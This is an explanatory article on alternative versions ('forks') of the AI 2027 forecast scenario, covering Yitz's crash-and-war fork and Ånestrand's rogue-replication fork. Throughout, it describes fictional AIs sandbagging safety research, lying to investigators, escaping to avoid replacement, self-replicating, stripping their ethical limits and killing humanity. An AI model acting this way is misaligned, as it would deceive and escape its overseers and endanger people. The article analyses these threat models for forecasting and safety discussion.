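# Forks of the AI 2027 scenario by other authors

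## The AI 2027 scenario and how other authors came to extend it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story, told mostly month by month, in which AI systems overtake humans at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published it online on 3 April 2025. The project meant it as a serious prediction and published research supplements to support its main numbers. Other writers have since reused its invented companies and timeline, changed one or a few of its assumptions, and written their own stories of what they think would follow. These stories are called forks, a term from software for a copy of a project's code that other programmers develop separately.

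Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario in which he foresaw American limits on chip exports and models that reason in written steps. Eli Lifland came to the project from competitive forecasting and Thomas Larsen from AI policy, while Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student, specialised in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in readable prose. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander takes no credit for the forecast and suggests reading the story as a fast case, since 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for the decisive events and the authors' medians fell later.

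### The story up to October 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the leading American company is an invented firm, OpenBrain, and its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. OpenBrain plans to build AIs that are good at AI research, use them to build better ones, and repeat. *AI 2027* tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5. The plot up to the turning point centers on four AI systems.

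| System | Appears in the story | Ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Codes well and helps with AI research, but fails at long tasks | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost matches top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Does any coding task the best human engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 4 at first, 10 by June |
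| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Beats every human at AI research | About 50 |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, but in February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the roughly three-terabyte file from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has been moving its chips into a closed zone at a nuclear power plant and has cut the site off from outside networks.

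Stealing the model narrows China's gap with OpenBrain but doesn't close it. In August, DeepCent is two months behind and still working at half of OpenBrain's pace, with 10% of the world's AI computing power to OpenBrain's 20%. From the theft onward, everyone at OpenBrain who wants to keep going can point to how close DeepCent is.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to how OpenBrain trains it. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and the part that rewards honesty works only where somebody can check the answer. Elsewhere, a claim that only looks honest earns as much reward as an honest one. Agent-3 already had this fault but did not plot against anyone. Agent-4 holds back on the small share of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

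OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4, but no proof. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety tasks, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, though these probes are known for false alarms. In October 2027 a whistleblower passes the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The story splits at the committee's decision on whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

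### The two endings

In the AI Futures Project's Race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the sole aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the company and then the government by being extraordinarily useful. China's leader, now frightened of both his own country's AI and America's, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the US President refuses. During 2028 both countries give their AIs a large role in the military and in a new robot economy, which is producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. The two countries' AIs then make a deal at humans' expense. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor that results from the deal, kills almost everyone with biological weapons and goes on to settle the solar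 system.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' Slowdown ending, the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies one at a time. Unable to coordinate their lies, the copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 is weaker (it speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4 by then) and still misaligned, but its overseers can read any plot it forms. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to give OpenBrain most of the computing power of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Safer-2, in January 2028, is aligned, and Safer-4,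 in April, is superintelligent. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and betrays its own government in a secret deal with Safer-4. Prosperity and space settlement follow, but ten to twenty executives and officials, most of them unelected, control the most powerful technology on Earth.

The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the October vote, but they disown many of the decisions in both branches and recommend neither ending. They have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a separate scenario for what they think should happen. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

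### Settings that a fork can change

Most of the forks revisit a handful of the plot choices in AI 2027. One is that a single American company, OpenBrain, dominates. Its domestic rivals are three to nine months behind, and they stay behind. By July 2027 they are releasing systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. This lead is why one committee's vote can decide the world's future. If two other firms had systems close to Agent-4, shutting it down at OpenBrain would settle much less.

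The scenario also sets China's position early. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and the theft narrows the gap without closing it. The October dilemma depends on a gap of about this size, because the committee could wait without risking OpenBrain's lead if DeepCent were years behind, and there would be no lead to protect if DeepCent were ahead.

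The scenario also has no rogue AIs, meaning systems that run and copy themselves without human control. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it escaped. It never escapes, and Agent-4 doesn't try to. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that somebody would eventually notice an escape, and that an AI that expects to design its own successor has more to gain by staying put and looking trustworthy. The same footnote gives three reasons why this could be wrong: the AI too might find it difficult to make a successor loyal; the penalty for a failed escape might be light, since a company in a race would probably patch the problem in a hurry; and copies outside the company could move fast because they wouldn't have to wait for human approval.

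AI 2027 also makes the easily missed assumption that nothing from outside the AI industry interrupts the build-up. The stock market rises 30% in 2026. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington, to no visible effect. The US and China both reposition forces around Taiwan, and some Chinese officials want to blockade or invade it, but there is no war through 2027.

The last of these settings is how Agent-4 responds to defeat. In the Slowdown ending it lies to its investigators and does little else. AI 2027's account of its psychology makes this partly plausible. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective seeks to preserve itself and grow. Once OpenBrain locks the shared memory, the half a million copies can no longer act as a collective, so they don't organise any resistance. But until then Agent-4 has been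 running OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is superhuman at hacking, so a reader may well doubt that it would let anyone lock the memory.

The authors mark several further points where the story could have gone another way, and these are reasonable places to start a fork. They think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In the scenario, Agent-3 and Agent-4 think in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that the model passes around internally in place of written reasoning and that humans cannot read. The authors acknowledge that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment is much easier to notice and their story becomes more optimistic.

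### A scenario that already contained a fork

*AI 2027* is easy to branch because its team wrote it one period at a time. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people informed the result. Since each period follows from the one before, a reader who disagrees with a step can identify the month where the disagreement starts and keep everything earlier.

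The AI 2027 authors branched the scenario themselves. They wrote the Race ending first and say they weren't aiming at any particular outcome. They then added a more hopeful branch "starting from roughly the same premises", which they say was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. The two endings therefore don't have the same standing as predictions. The Race ending is what the authors thought most plausible, while the Slowdown ending describes what they thought would most likely have to happen from October 2027 for humans to stay in control. Reading the two as a controlled comparison that differs only in the vote gives the vote too much credit, because the good outcome also depends on the outside researchers succeeding, the President merging the companies and the new training method working in time.

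David Abecassis, who was outside the core team but gave the authors ideas and feedback at an early stage, also wrote an early fork of the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him and links to the fork.

### What makes a text a fork

A fork has four parts: an inherited world, which is everything the author keeps from the base scenario; a branch point, which is the date in the story when the fork departs from it; a changed assumption, which the author deliberately sets differently; and consequences, which the author must work out from the other three. In the Slowdown ending, the inherited world is the whole story up to October 2027, the branch point is the committee's meeting, and the changed assumption is that two of the ten members vote the other way. Everything from the locked memory bank onwards should follow from these, though, as just noted, the authors also influenced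 the outcome.

Readers need to know which parts of a fork its author assumed and which are supposed to follow from those assumptions, because the two are open to different objections. If the author of a fork that ends in war simply assumed the war, readers can only object that the assumption is unlikely or uninteresting, but if the war is supposed to follow from something else, the author has to explain how. Some forks make the distinction easy. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) opens with the two settings it changes: OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals only a month behind, and the outcome in which OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's misalignment and simply shuts it down no longer holds. In other forks, the reader has to work out what the author changed.

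A rival scenario written from scratch builds its own world. One example is L Rudolf L's *A History of The Future*, which Alexander acknowledges among the predecessors of *AI 2027* and which came out too early to borrow OpenBrain or the October vote. Comparing the two is instructive in a general way, but they differ in so many respects that nobody can say which difference produces which result. A fork gives up the freedom to build its own world, but this makes it possible to trace results to particular differences.

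Some critiques reject much of the scenario without being forks. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) expects large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, to plateau, and lists predictions for the end of 2027 that contradict the scenario almost point by point: no automated AI research, no theft of weights by Chinese spies, and no government committee with real power to pause. Lunt also criticises the AI 2027 authors' estimate of how long it takes to get from an AI that codes better than any human to one that does all AI research better than any human. The authors split the question into four cases, gave them probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and guessed that they would take zero, two, five and five years of purely human effort, respectively. Lunt suspects that the probabilities are so close to 25% because there are four cases, and calls the whole chain of estimates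 guesswork.

Lunt's complaint about the speed of the story is reasonable, and AI 2027 partly concedes it by allowing that the rise from research assistant to superhuman AI could go up to about five times slower or faster. But Lunt doesn't write a fork, which would assume the lower speed and then narrate how DeepCent, the White House and OpenBrain's safety team respond to one another under the new conditions.

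### Why people wrote them

At the October 2027 decision in AI 2027, the authors tell readers they would love to see scenarios that branch off from theirs "from wherever you think we first start to go wrong". In a footnote, they invite anyone working on a critique or an alternative to get in touch. Alexander hoped that even people who rejected the timeline would start "talking specifics about why they disagree". Lunt's post opens with another of his remarks, that the scenario should be concrete enough for people to decide it is wrong and write their own.

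The AI Futures Project also offered money through its "bets and bounties" programme. It promised $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on a forecast important enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. People who disagreed with a forecast could also propose a bet. The project gave three examples of work that would have met the standard for an alternative scenario: *A History of The Future*, *AI and Leviathan* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three are older than *AI 2027*, so none is a fork, and the terms don't require one, though a writer who chooses to write a fork starts with two years of plot already in place.

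It isn't clear whether anyone has received a prize. *About Us* sets out the terms but names no winner. In July 2026, fifteen months after publication, the scenario's front page still described the prizes for alternative scenarios as planned. That could mean that no entry had been good enough, or only that nobody had updated the text.

The request for forks proper came through the *AI Futures Project* stream at MATS, a research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. The mentors in this stream are Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, who wrote the content of *AI 2027*. Their list of possible projects begins with writing scenarios that branch off the main one and explore what might happen "if important variables are changed". They suggest using these to develop detailed models of particular threats and detailed "theories of victory", or accounts of how things could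 turn out well. Fellows meet their mentors every week, so they can check a fork against the mentors' own understanding of the scenario's world, which should help with consistency. The arrangement probably also makes fellows less likely to challenge the assumptions that the mentors hold most firmly, such as the idea that AI research speeds itself up once automated.

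## A fork in which a crash, a war and protests delay superhuman AI

Three days after AI 2027 went online, Yitz (2025) posted a fork of it, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The fork keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and most of the scenario's technical assumptions. But a market crash, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and public hostility to AI all interrupt the build-up of computing power, which nothing outside the industry does in AI 2027, and superhuman AI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade. The fork diverges in mid-2025, the first period of the base scenario, so it keeps hardly any of the original plot.

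Yitz offers the story as a proof of concept for readers who came away from AI 2027 thinking its outcome was inevitable, and doesn't think it is the most likely future. The title has quotation marks because the story is optimistic only by comparison. It includes a depression, a war and terrorists who use an old OpenBrain model to kill people more effectively, and Yitz calls it "in many ways quite horrific".

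### How each shock cuts the supply of computing power

The crash comes first. In mid-2025 a trade war escalates, OpenBrain's share price collapses, and its purchase of data centres worth billions of dollars falls through. The company can only just afford its next training run. To win back investors, it releases a model months early that is less well aligned than the public has come to expect. By the end of the year people are talking about a "Second Great Depression", and most of the AI companies that existed in January have closed or are in serious financial trouble. OpenBrain may have the world's biggest data centre, as it wanted, but it has "only" quadrupled its computing power.

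In early 2026 the economy stops falling without really recovering. The United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain salvages old chips instead of ordering new ones, since no competitor can overtake it. China depends on older and smuggled chips and can't match even this slow pace. In late 2026 it invades Taiwan. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from the island. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. The United States and China both rush to build a replacement, but even the most optimistic projections put it more than four years away.

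Public anger at AI builds more slowly. It grows during 2025, although most people have more pressing worries. Early in 2026, OpenBrain releases a cheap video generator, which turns the film industry and much of the media further against AI. After the invasion makes chips scarce, the President limits the share that OpenBrain can use for itself. China sets no such limit and pools its chips.

By early 2027 DeepCent finally has an edge. Its new model, A1, took more than 90 days to train on most of the company's servers, so DeepCent has little capacity to train a bigger one. A1 triples the speed of research, but then progress stalls. By the end of the year new products still appear constantly, but most changes are cosmetic and the world is heading for an AI winter, a long period of little progress and investment. Yitz ends by hoping that two world leaders might agree to restrict new chip factories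 until somebody has solved alignment.

The war causes most of the delay in this scenario. A crash or a presidential order leaves a company with fewer chips, but the number can start growing again the next year. Losing TSMC stops that growth for at least four years. The crash matters mainly because it has already disrupted plans for factories elsewhere, which makes the loss of TSMC harder to repair.

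Yitz's claim that the divergence is political and not technical is only partly true. In AI 2027, about half of progress comes from better algorithms, which AI researchers can keep improving with the chips they already have. Yitz allows that efficiency could still rise about a hundredfold before reaching theoretical limits. To stop A1 from finding those gains quickly, he adds the technical assumption that copies of A1 think too much alike, so DeepCent gets something like ten very fast researchers instead of the thousands it had hoped for. He also has efficiency gains level off, so that the cost of computing only halves by the end of 2027. At one halving a year, a hundredfold gain would take between six and seven years, which fits his claim about the decade. At the speeds in AI 2027, the gain would come sooner, and the chip shortage would delay superhuman AI by much less.

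### The comments on the post

A commenter, mishka, called the assumption about similar copies very questionable and an important crux. The story seems to depend on that assumption.

Vladimir Nesov thought that a slowdown might come without a political shock. His comments concern Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that data centres were about to install in large numbers. A Blackwell system links 72 chips closely enough to act as one unit, compared with eight in the previous systems that companies actually bought. A model writing a long answer has to keep data about all the earlier text in fast memory. Linking more chips provides more of that memory, so the system can work on more answers at once and each answer costs less. Nesov expected this to produce a lot of visible progress by late 2025. But he considered it a one-time gain, because units of 72 are already about large enough for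 the models that companies could sensibly train, and larger units would add much less.

Nesov thought that what happens by 2027 would then depend on whether companies have reliable agents, meaning AIs good enough to automate AI research. If they do, revenue and investment would keep climbing. If they don't, spending would stall at around $100 billion for a single training system, and the three- to fivefold increase in computing power by then wouldn't be enough to change much. He thought nobody could know which would happen, even inside the leading companies. Roman Leventov replied that the models of early 2025 could already support very reliable agents, and that engineers only had to build better software around them and spend more on running them. Yitz's political shocks would matter most if Leventov is right, because progress would slow anyway without reliable agents.

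StanislavKrym questioned whether the delay would do any good. He described a case in which America and China lose Taiwan's factories but still arrive, by 2030 or earlier, at similarly poorly aligned models, with neither able to slow down and reassess. His numbers are shaky. His own calculation assumed that America would produce no chips, which he admitted was an oversimplification. ChatGPT gave him overlapping estimates of the computing power the two countries would produce, but he suspected that these overstated American capabilities. Even so, the possibility makes it hard to read the story as good news, because in AI 2027 a comfortable lead allows America to slow down.

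Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the post ends too soon. He found it plausible that the loss of Taiwanese chips would prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, from arriving in 2027. But he wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029, how long AGI would take to arrive, and how that would end for humanity. In a second comment he wrote that very few people had taken up the offer of prizes for alternative scenarios, and that Yitz's was the frontrunner for quality but fell short of the bar, mainly because of where it stopped. Yitz did not take up the invitation to continue, and as of August 2026 *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* still ended in December 2027. The objection is fair, because Yitz says at the outset that superhuman AI doesn't arrive this decade but doesn't describe the decade's remaining years.

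### Three unlikely shocks and one likely interruption

The AI Futures Project welcomed the post and agreed that events could go this way. It said it had left such events out of AI 2027 because it wrote down the most likely development at each step. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30% chance of happening, for example, a scenario written this way would leave out all three, even though at least one of them would probably happen. The project found Yitz's version, in which all three happen, more eventful than it was ready for.

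If the shocks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, about 66%, and the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The combination with no shocks is still the most likely, because a crash alone, a war alone and unrest alone each have a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 15%. An author who has to choose one combination should therefore choose the one without shocks, but expect it to be wrong about two times in three.

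The 30% figures are illustrations, and treating the shocks as independent is a simplification that doesn't fit Yitz's plot. In that plot, the trade war ends America's chip imports, which makes Washington less willing to defend Taiwan, and the war creates the shortage that leads the President to ration chips. Links like these make the shocks more likely to occur together. For example, if each shock still has a 30% chance overall, but a crash raises the chance of war and of unrest to 60% each, then war and unrest must each have a chance of about 17% without a crash. The chance of at least one shock falls from 66% to 52%, while the chance of all three rises from 2.7% to almost 11%. If the shocks always occurred together, both figures would be 30%, and the claim that something will probably interrupt the build-up would be false.

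So Yitz's combination is less far-fetched than the calculation assuming independence suggests. But one shock could also make another less likely. In his story, the depression gives people so much else to worry about that few think about AI, which should make protests against it less likely. If the shocks tend not to happen together, the chance of at least one is higher than 66%.

In a response to the technology writer Azeem Azhar, the AI Futures Project considered how long a shock would delay AI. Azhar had estimated that tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15–17% more expensive, or more. The project accepted the figure but pointed out that the computing power behind the largest AI model grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% price rise would delay growth by about six weeks, and even losing half of all computing power would delay it by six months. The project allowed for a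 delay of a few months. It thought a full recession might matter more but would still probably cause only a constant percentage reduction.

This is convincing for tariffs but less so for a depression, because the fourfold growth depends on companies spending more every year. In the project's own *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) halve the growth rate of computing power from 2029 because investment can't keep rising as fast. A depression in 2025 could bring that slowdown forward by several years.

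### Why the most likely year came before the median

The modal year for an event is the most likely year for it to happen. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance it will have happened. The risk of shocks makes the median later than the mode, because shocks can delay superhuman AI by years but can't bring it forward by much.

To see how, suppose that superhuman AI arrives in 2027 if nothing interrupts it, and that unrest delays it by one year, a crash by two and a war by four. These delays are invented for the example, and they add up if more than one event occurs. The last column uses the same linked probabilities as before.

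| Shocks | Arrival | Chance if the shocks are independent | Chance if a crash makes the others likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 34.3% | 48.1% |
| Unrest | 2028 | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| Crash | 2029 | 14.7% | 4.8% |
| Crash and unrest | 2030 | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| War | 2031 | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| War and unrest | 2032 | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| War and crash | 2033 | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| All three | 2034 | 2.7% | 10.8% |

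If the shocks are independent, 2027 is by far the most likely year, but the cumulative probability reaches only 49% in 2028, so the median is 2029. If the shocks are linked, the median is a year earlier, in 2028, but the chance of waiting until 2033 or 2034 doubles from 9% to 18%. The average delay is 2.1 years in both cases.

The real forecasts followed a similar pattern. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median forecasts for AGI when the scenario came out as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The story used an earlier date partly because Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team started writing. According to Astral Codex Ten, they kept the year because it was still his modal prediction and "because it would be annoying to change". Several newspapers later compared that modal year with the authors' newer medians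 and reported a large shift to later dates, but Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Shocks explain only part of the gap between mode and median. The gap also appears in the models in Lifland and Jurkovic, which assume no catastrophes, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. In April 2025, Lifland's preferred model gave 2027 as the most likely year for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and December 2028 as the median. Technical steps can also overrun. Lifland guessed that AIs would take six months to learn to work without outside feedback, with an 80% range from less than one month to 45 months, so this step could finish about five months early or more than three years late. A forecast that adds up several such steps will have a median later than its mode even without shocks.

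Lifland and Jurkovic then adjusted their results for factors outside the models, including geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's median moved from 2028 to 2030 and Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028. Those extra years may not all be an allowance for shocks like Yitz's, since Lifland has explained that he also moved his date back because he didn't fully trust the model. In August 2026 the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) conceded that the forecasters had never been clear about whether they allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Their published material implied that they did, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who takes a crash or a war over Taiwan seriously has to add the delay themselves.

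## A fork in which AIs copy themselves across the internet from 2026

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), published eight weeks after AI 2027, adds AIs that run loose on the internet, which never happens in the original scenario. In mid-2026 a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download, and people set copies of it loose. A year later, about 1.7 million rogue AIs are running. OpenBrain still builds its Agents roughly on schedule, but it loses control of Agent-2 and then Agent-4.

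Ånestrand writes the blog Forecasting AI Futures. He says in *Anticipating AI Keeping Up With What We Build* that he co-founded an AI safety group in Gothenburg in 2023. In *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, he planned to write one or two detailed scenarios, wait a few months to see what came true, and revise his methods. The fork suits that plan because it contains many dates and head counts that can be checked against what happens.

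Other readers also thought AI 2027 was too orderly. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from April 2025, he expected worse information security than the scenario describes, more rogue agents, and more confusion and anger about whether AIs are persons. All of these appear in Ånestrand's story.

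### A hundred thousand rogue AIs by November 2026

In Ånestrand's fork, the first AI that could keep itself running on rented computers and copy itself without human help exists by early 2026. Nothing happens for about six months, until somebody open-sources a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately release copies with instructions to spread and some cryptocurrency to start with. Governments form teams to hunt down the copies, but there are soon too many to eliminate without switching off most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much. The teams target the most damaging copies first, and governments start building systems to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power.

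By November about 100,000 rogue AIs are running, and 70% of them exist to make money, legally or otherwise. They dominate partly because many had funding from the person or company that launched them, and partly because an AI that only makes money can pay for more copies of itself. Another 20% are cyberweapons, which states like because their origin is easy to hide and they take risks that human hackers would avoid. Another 7% have various goals, from helping as many people as possible to spreading some message, and a few have instructions to do whatever they want.

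The last 3%, or about 3,000 AIs, are out to do harm. Malicious people launched some, and curious people launched others to see what would happen. Others became destructive after somebody talked them out of their safeguards, or after they retrained themselves to remove ethical limits. Governments concentrate on this group, which keeps it small, but AIs from the other groups keep drifting into it. Most of its attacks on power grids, ports and water plants fail, since these AIs hack only about as well as human professionals. They do better against targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, because those have weak defenses, and poorer countries suffer most.

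Ånestrand counts an AI as rogue if nobody could stop it, even if it still follows its owner's instructions. More than half of the rogue AIs in November 2026 still serve some human purpose, because most of the moneymakers send some of their earnings to whoever launched them and the cyberweapons work for states. Until Agent-4 escapes, the fork is mostly about people misusing AI rather than about misaligned AIs.

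### Agent-2 leaks, and a pandemic follows

As in AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. But in Ånestrand's version, the US government responds by letting Agent-2 conduct cyberattacks on its own. On AI 2027's scale, where superhuman ability starts at about 2, Agent-2 scores 1.9 for hacking, 2.3 for coding and 1.6 for bioweapons. Agent-2 rents computers to work from, and a cloud company notices the unusual workload. Reporting it to the authorities would probably mean losing the machines without compensation, so the company, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them. Outsiders persuade a few other copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights.

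Within a month, anyone with enough computers can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the older rogue AIs. OpenBrain's rivals get it too, which puts them only two months behind. OpenBrain then has little reason to keep Agent-2 to itself and releases it in April. By then there are about a million rogue AIs, and the share doing cyberwarfare has risen from 20% to 25%.

The public is divided over the rogue AIs. Some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people, while several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million people campaign for AI rights. One person in five thinks AIs should have some legal rights. Many countries make it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, though a few welcome the extra labour. Cloud companies resent having to verify their customers' identities because rogue AIs are good customers. The rules make computing power harder to get, but legislators wrote most of them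 with weaker models in mind, and Agent-2 usually gets around them.

A terrorist group has started using Agent-2 to develop a pathogen, although poor laboratory equipment slows it by months. In August 2027 an engineered pandemic breaks out, and Ånestrand leaves open whether it came from the terrorists or from careless research. People who might have worked from home must compete with AIs that do remote jobs for less than a person can live on. In October, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer AI. It escapes, copies itself widely and begins work on Agent-5.

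The breakout frightens the United States and China into working together. By early 2028 they have jointly built an aligned superintelligence, Consensus-1, and introduced secure hardware meant to deprive rogue AIs of computing power. (Consensus-1 is also the name of the AI that kills almost everyone in the Race ending.) Agent-5 has fewer resources, but a war could destroy both sides, so it negotiates and receives territory in space. The world settles into two politically balanced "half-worlds", presumably an American and a Chinese one, which expand into the solar system together while superintelligent AI oversees their treaties.

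### Four older stories about escaped AIs

Ånestrand prepared for the October breakout in an earlier post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* He was planning a fork in which the first rogue AIs would be too dumb to matter much, so he could reuse most of AI 2027 up to October 2027. He would have to work out later events himself, because the base scenario doesn't cover an escaped superhuman AI researcher. To get ideas, he compared four existing stories in which AIs escape.

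| Story | The escape | How the AI improves afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Nobody notices | Mostly inside the company that built it | It releases engineered pathogens and outlasts the survivors |
| *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* | The company announces it | The story doesn't cover this | Riots, an emergency defence programme and demands to the US president |
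| *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* | Nobody notices | Trains itself on a huge number of hijacked machines | It wipes out humanity within a month |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Several weak AIs leak, and everybody knows | Shortages of data and computing power hold AI back | The internet splits up and weak states fail, with rogue AIs as one cause among many |

In the fork, as in *AI and Leviathan*, the world has lived with weaker rogue AIs for a while before a dangerous one escapes. People discover the escape at once, as in *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*. Ånestrand expected Agent-4 to then lie low, more like the AI in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, since an open attack might provoke governments into shutting down AI chips worldwide. He also expected OpenBrain to send modified versions of Agent-4 after it. He hadn't settled whether governments would pause AI development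 or speed it up, but in the finished fork they build a superintelligence of their own.

He said he was comparing the stories and their assumptions, not asking which was most plausible. That is the right way to use them, because four works of fiction can suggest what an author should think about but aren't evidence. Even if all four had agreed on a point, that might only have been because their authors had read similar things.

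### Where the finished fork leaves AI 2027

The finished story diverges from AI 2027 well before October 2027. By April, Agent-2 has leaked and OpenBrain has released it, whereas in the base scenario the company keeps it in-house. OpenBrain's American rivals are two months behind, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027. The August pandemic has no counterpart in the base scenario.

Most of this follows from the American decision in February 2027 to use Agent-2 as an autonomous weapon. Although Ånestrand's fork formally begins in mid-2026, this decision changes the story most. The wave of weaker AIs in 2026 gives governments practice with such weapons and creates a black market where AIs can find work, but without it Agent-2 would still leak, and there would still be a large population of rogue copies in spring 2027.

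In other respects the fork stays suspiciously close to AI 2027. Ånestrand gives OpenBrain a net approval rating of −32% in April 2027, compared with −28% in the original, and has 8% of Americans naming AI as the country's most pressing problem, up from 5%. By then a million rogue AIs are running, and there have been scams, attacks on infrastructure and mass protests. It's hard to believe that these events would change opinion so little. OpenBrain also still reaches Agent-4 by October, despite an uncertain economy and a pandemic. Either could have delayed it, as the crash and the war delay superhuman AI in Yitz's fork. Ånestrand seems to have added the effects of rogue AIs to the existing timeline without asking often enough how they would change it.

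### When replication becomes possible and what sets it off

Ånestrand supports the story with a series of analyses, including a forecast of when AIs will be able to replicate on their own. In the story, this happens in early 2026. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team first reports this ability in January 2027, in Agent-2, so the fork appears to bring the danger forward by about a year.

The two dates are for different abilities, though. Agent-2 would have to break out of a company that is guarding it. Anybody can download the fork's first rogue AIs, and some users give them money, so they need only pay for computers, keep themselves running, and evade the people looking for them. This is easier than breaking out, which makes the earlier date more reasonable.

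On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median of November 2026, with the middle half of the probability between December 2025 and October 2027. The fork's date of early 2026 is inside that range, but only two people had made a forecast, so the agreement is very weak evidence for the date.

Another of the analyses covers possible triggers for the first wave, from which Ånestrand chose an open release. This is one of the stronger parts of the fork because the model doesn't have to be misaligned or want to survive. Nobody can take the model back once it is released, and only a few of the many people who download it have to be reckless or malicious. ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity, is a precedent.

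One LessWrong commenter thought that OpenBrain would prevent this. Its researchers could ask Agent-2 whether the open model was misaligned or whether terrorists could retrain it. If either was true, OpenBrain would lobby for laws against open models, and perhaps for the government to confiscate the rival's computers, while if neither was true, the model would be harmless.

The timing is a problem for this objection, since the open release happens in mid-2026 and Agent-2 doesn't appear until January 2027. OpenBrain would have to rely on Agent-1 and get a law passed in the roughly six months between the first capable AI and the release. Passing the two tests also wouldn't make the model harmless. Most of the rogue AIs in the fork only try to make money, and an AI can run scams and pay for copies of itself without hidden goals or weapons expertise.

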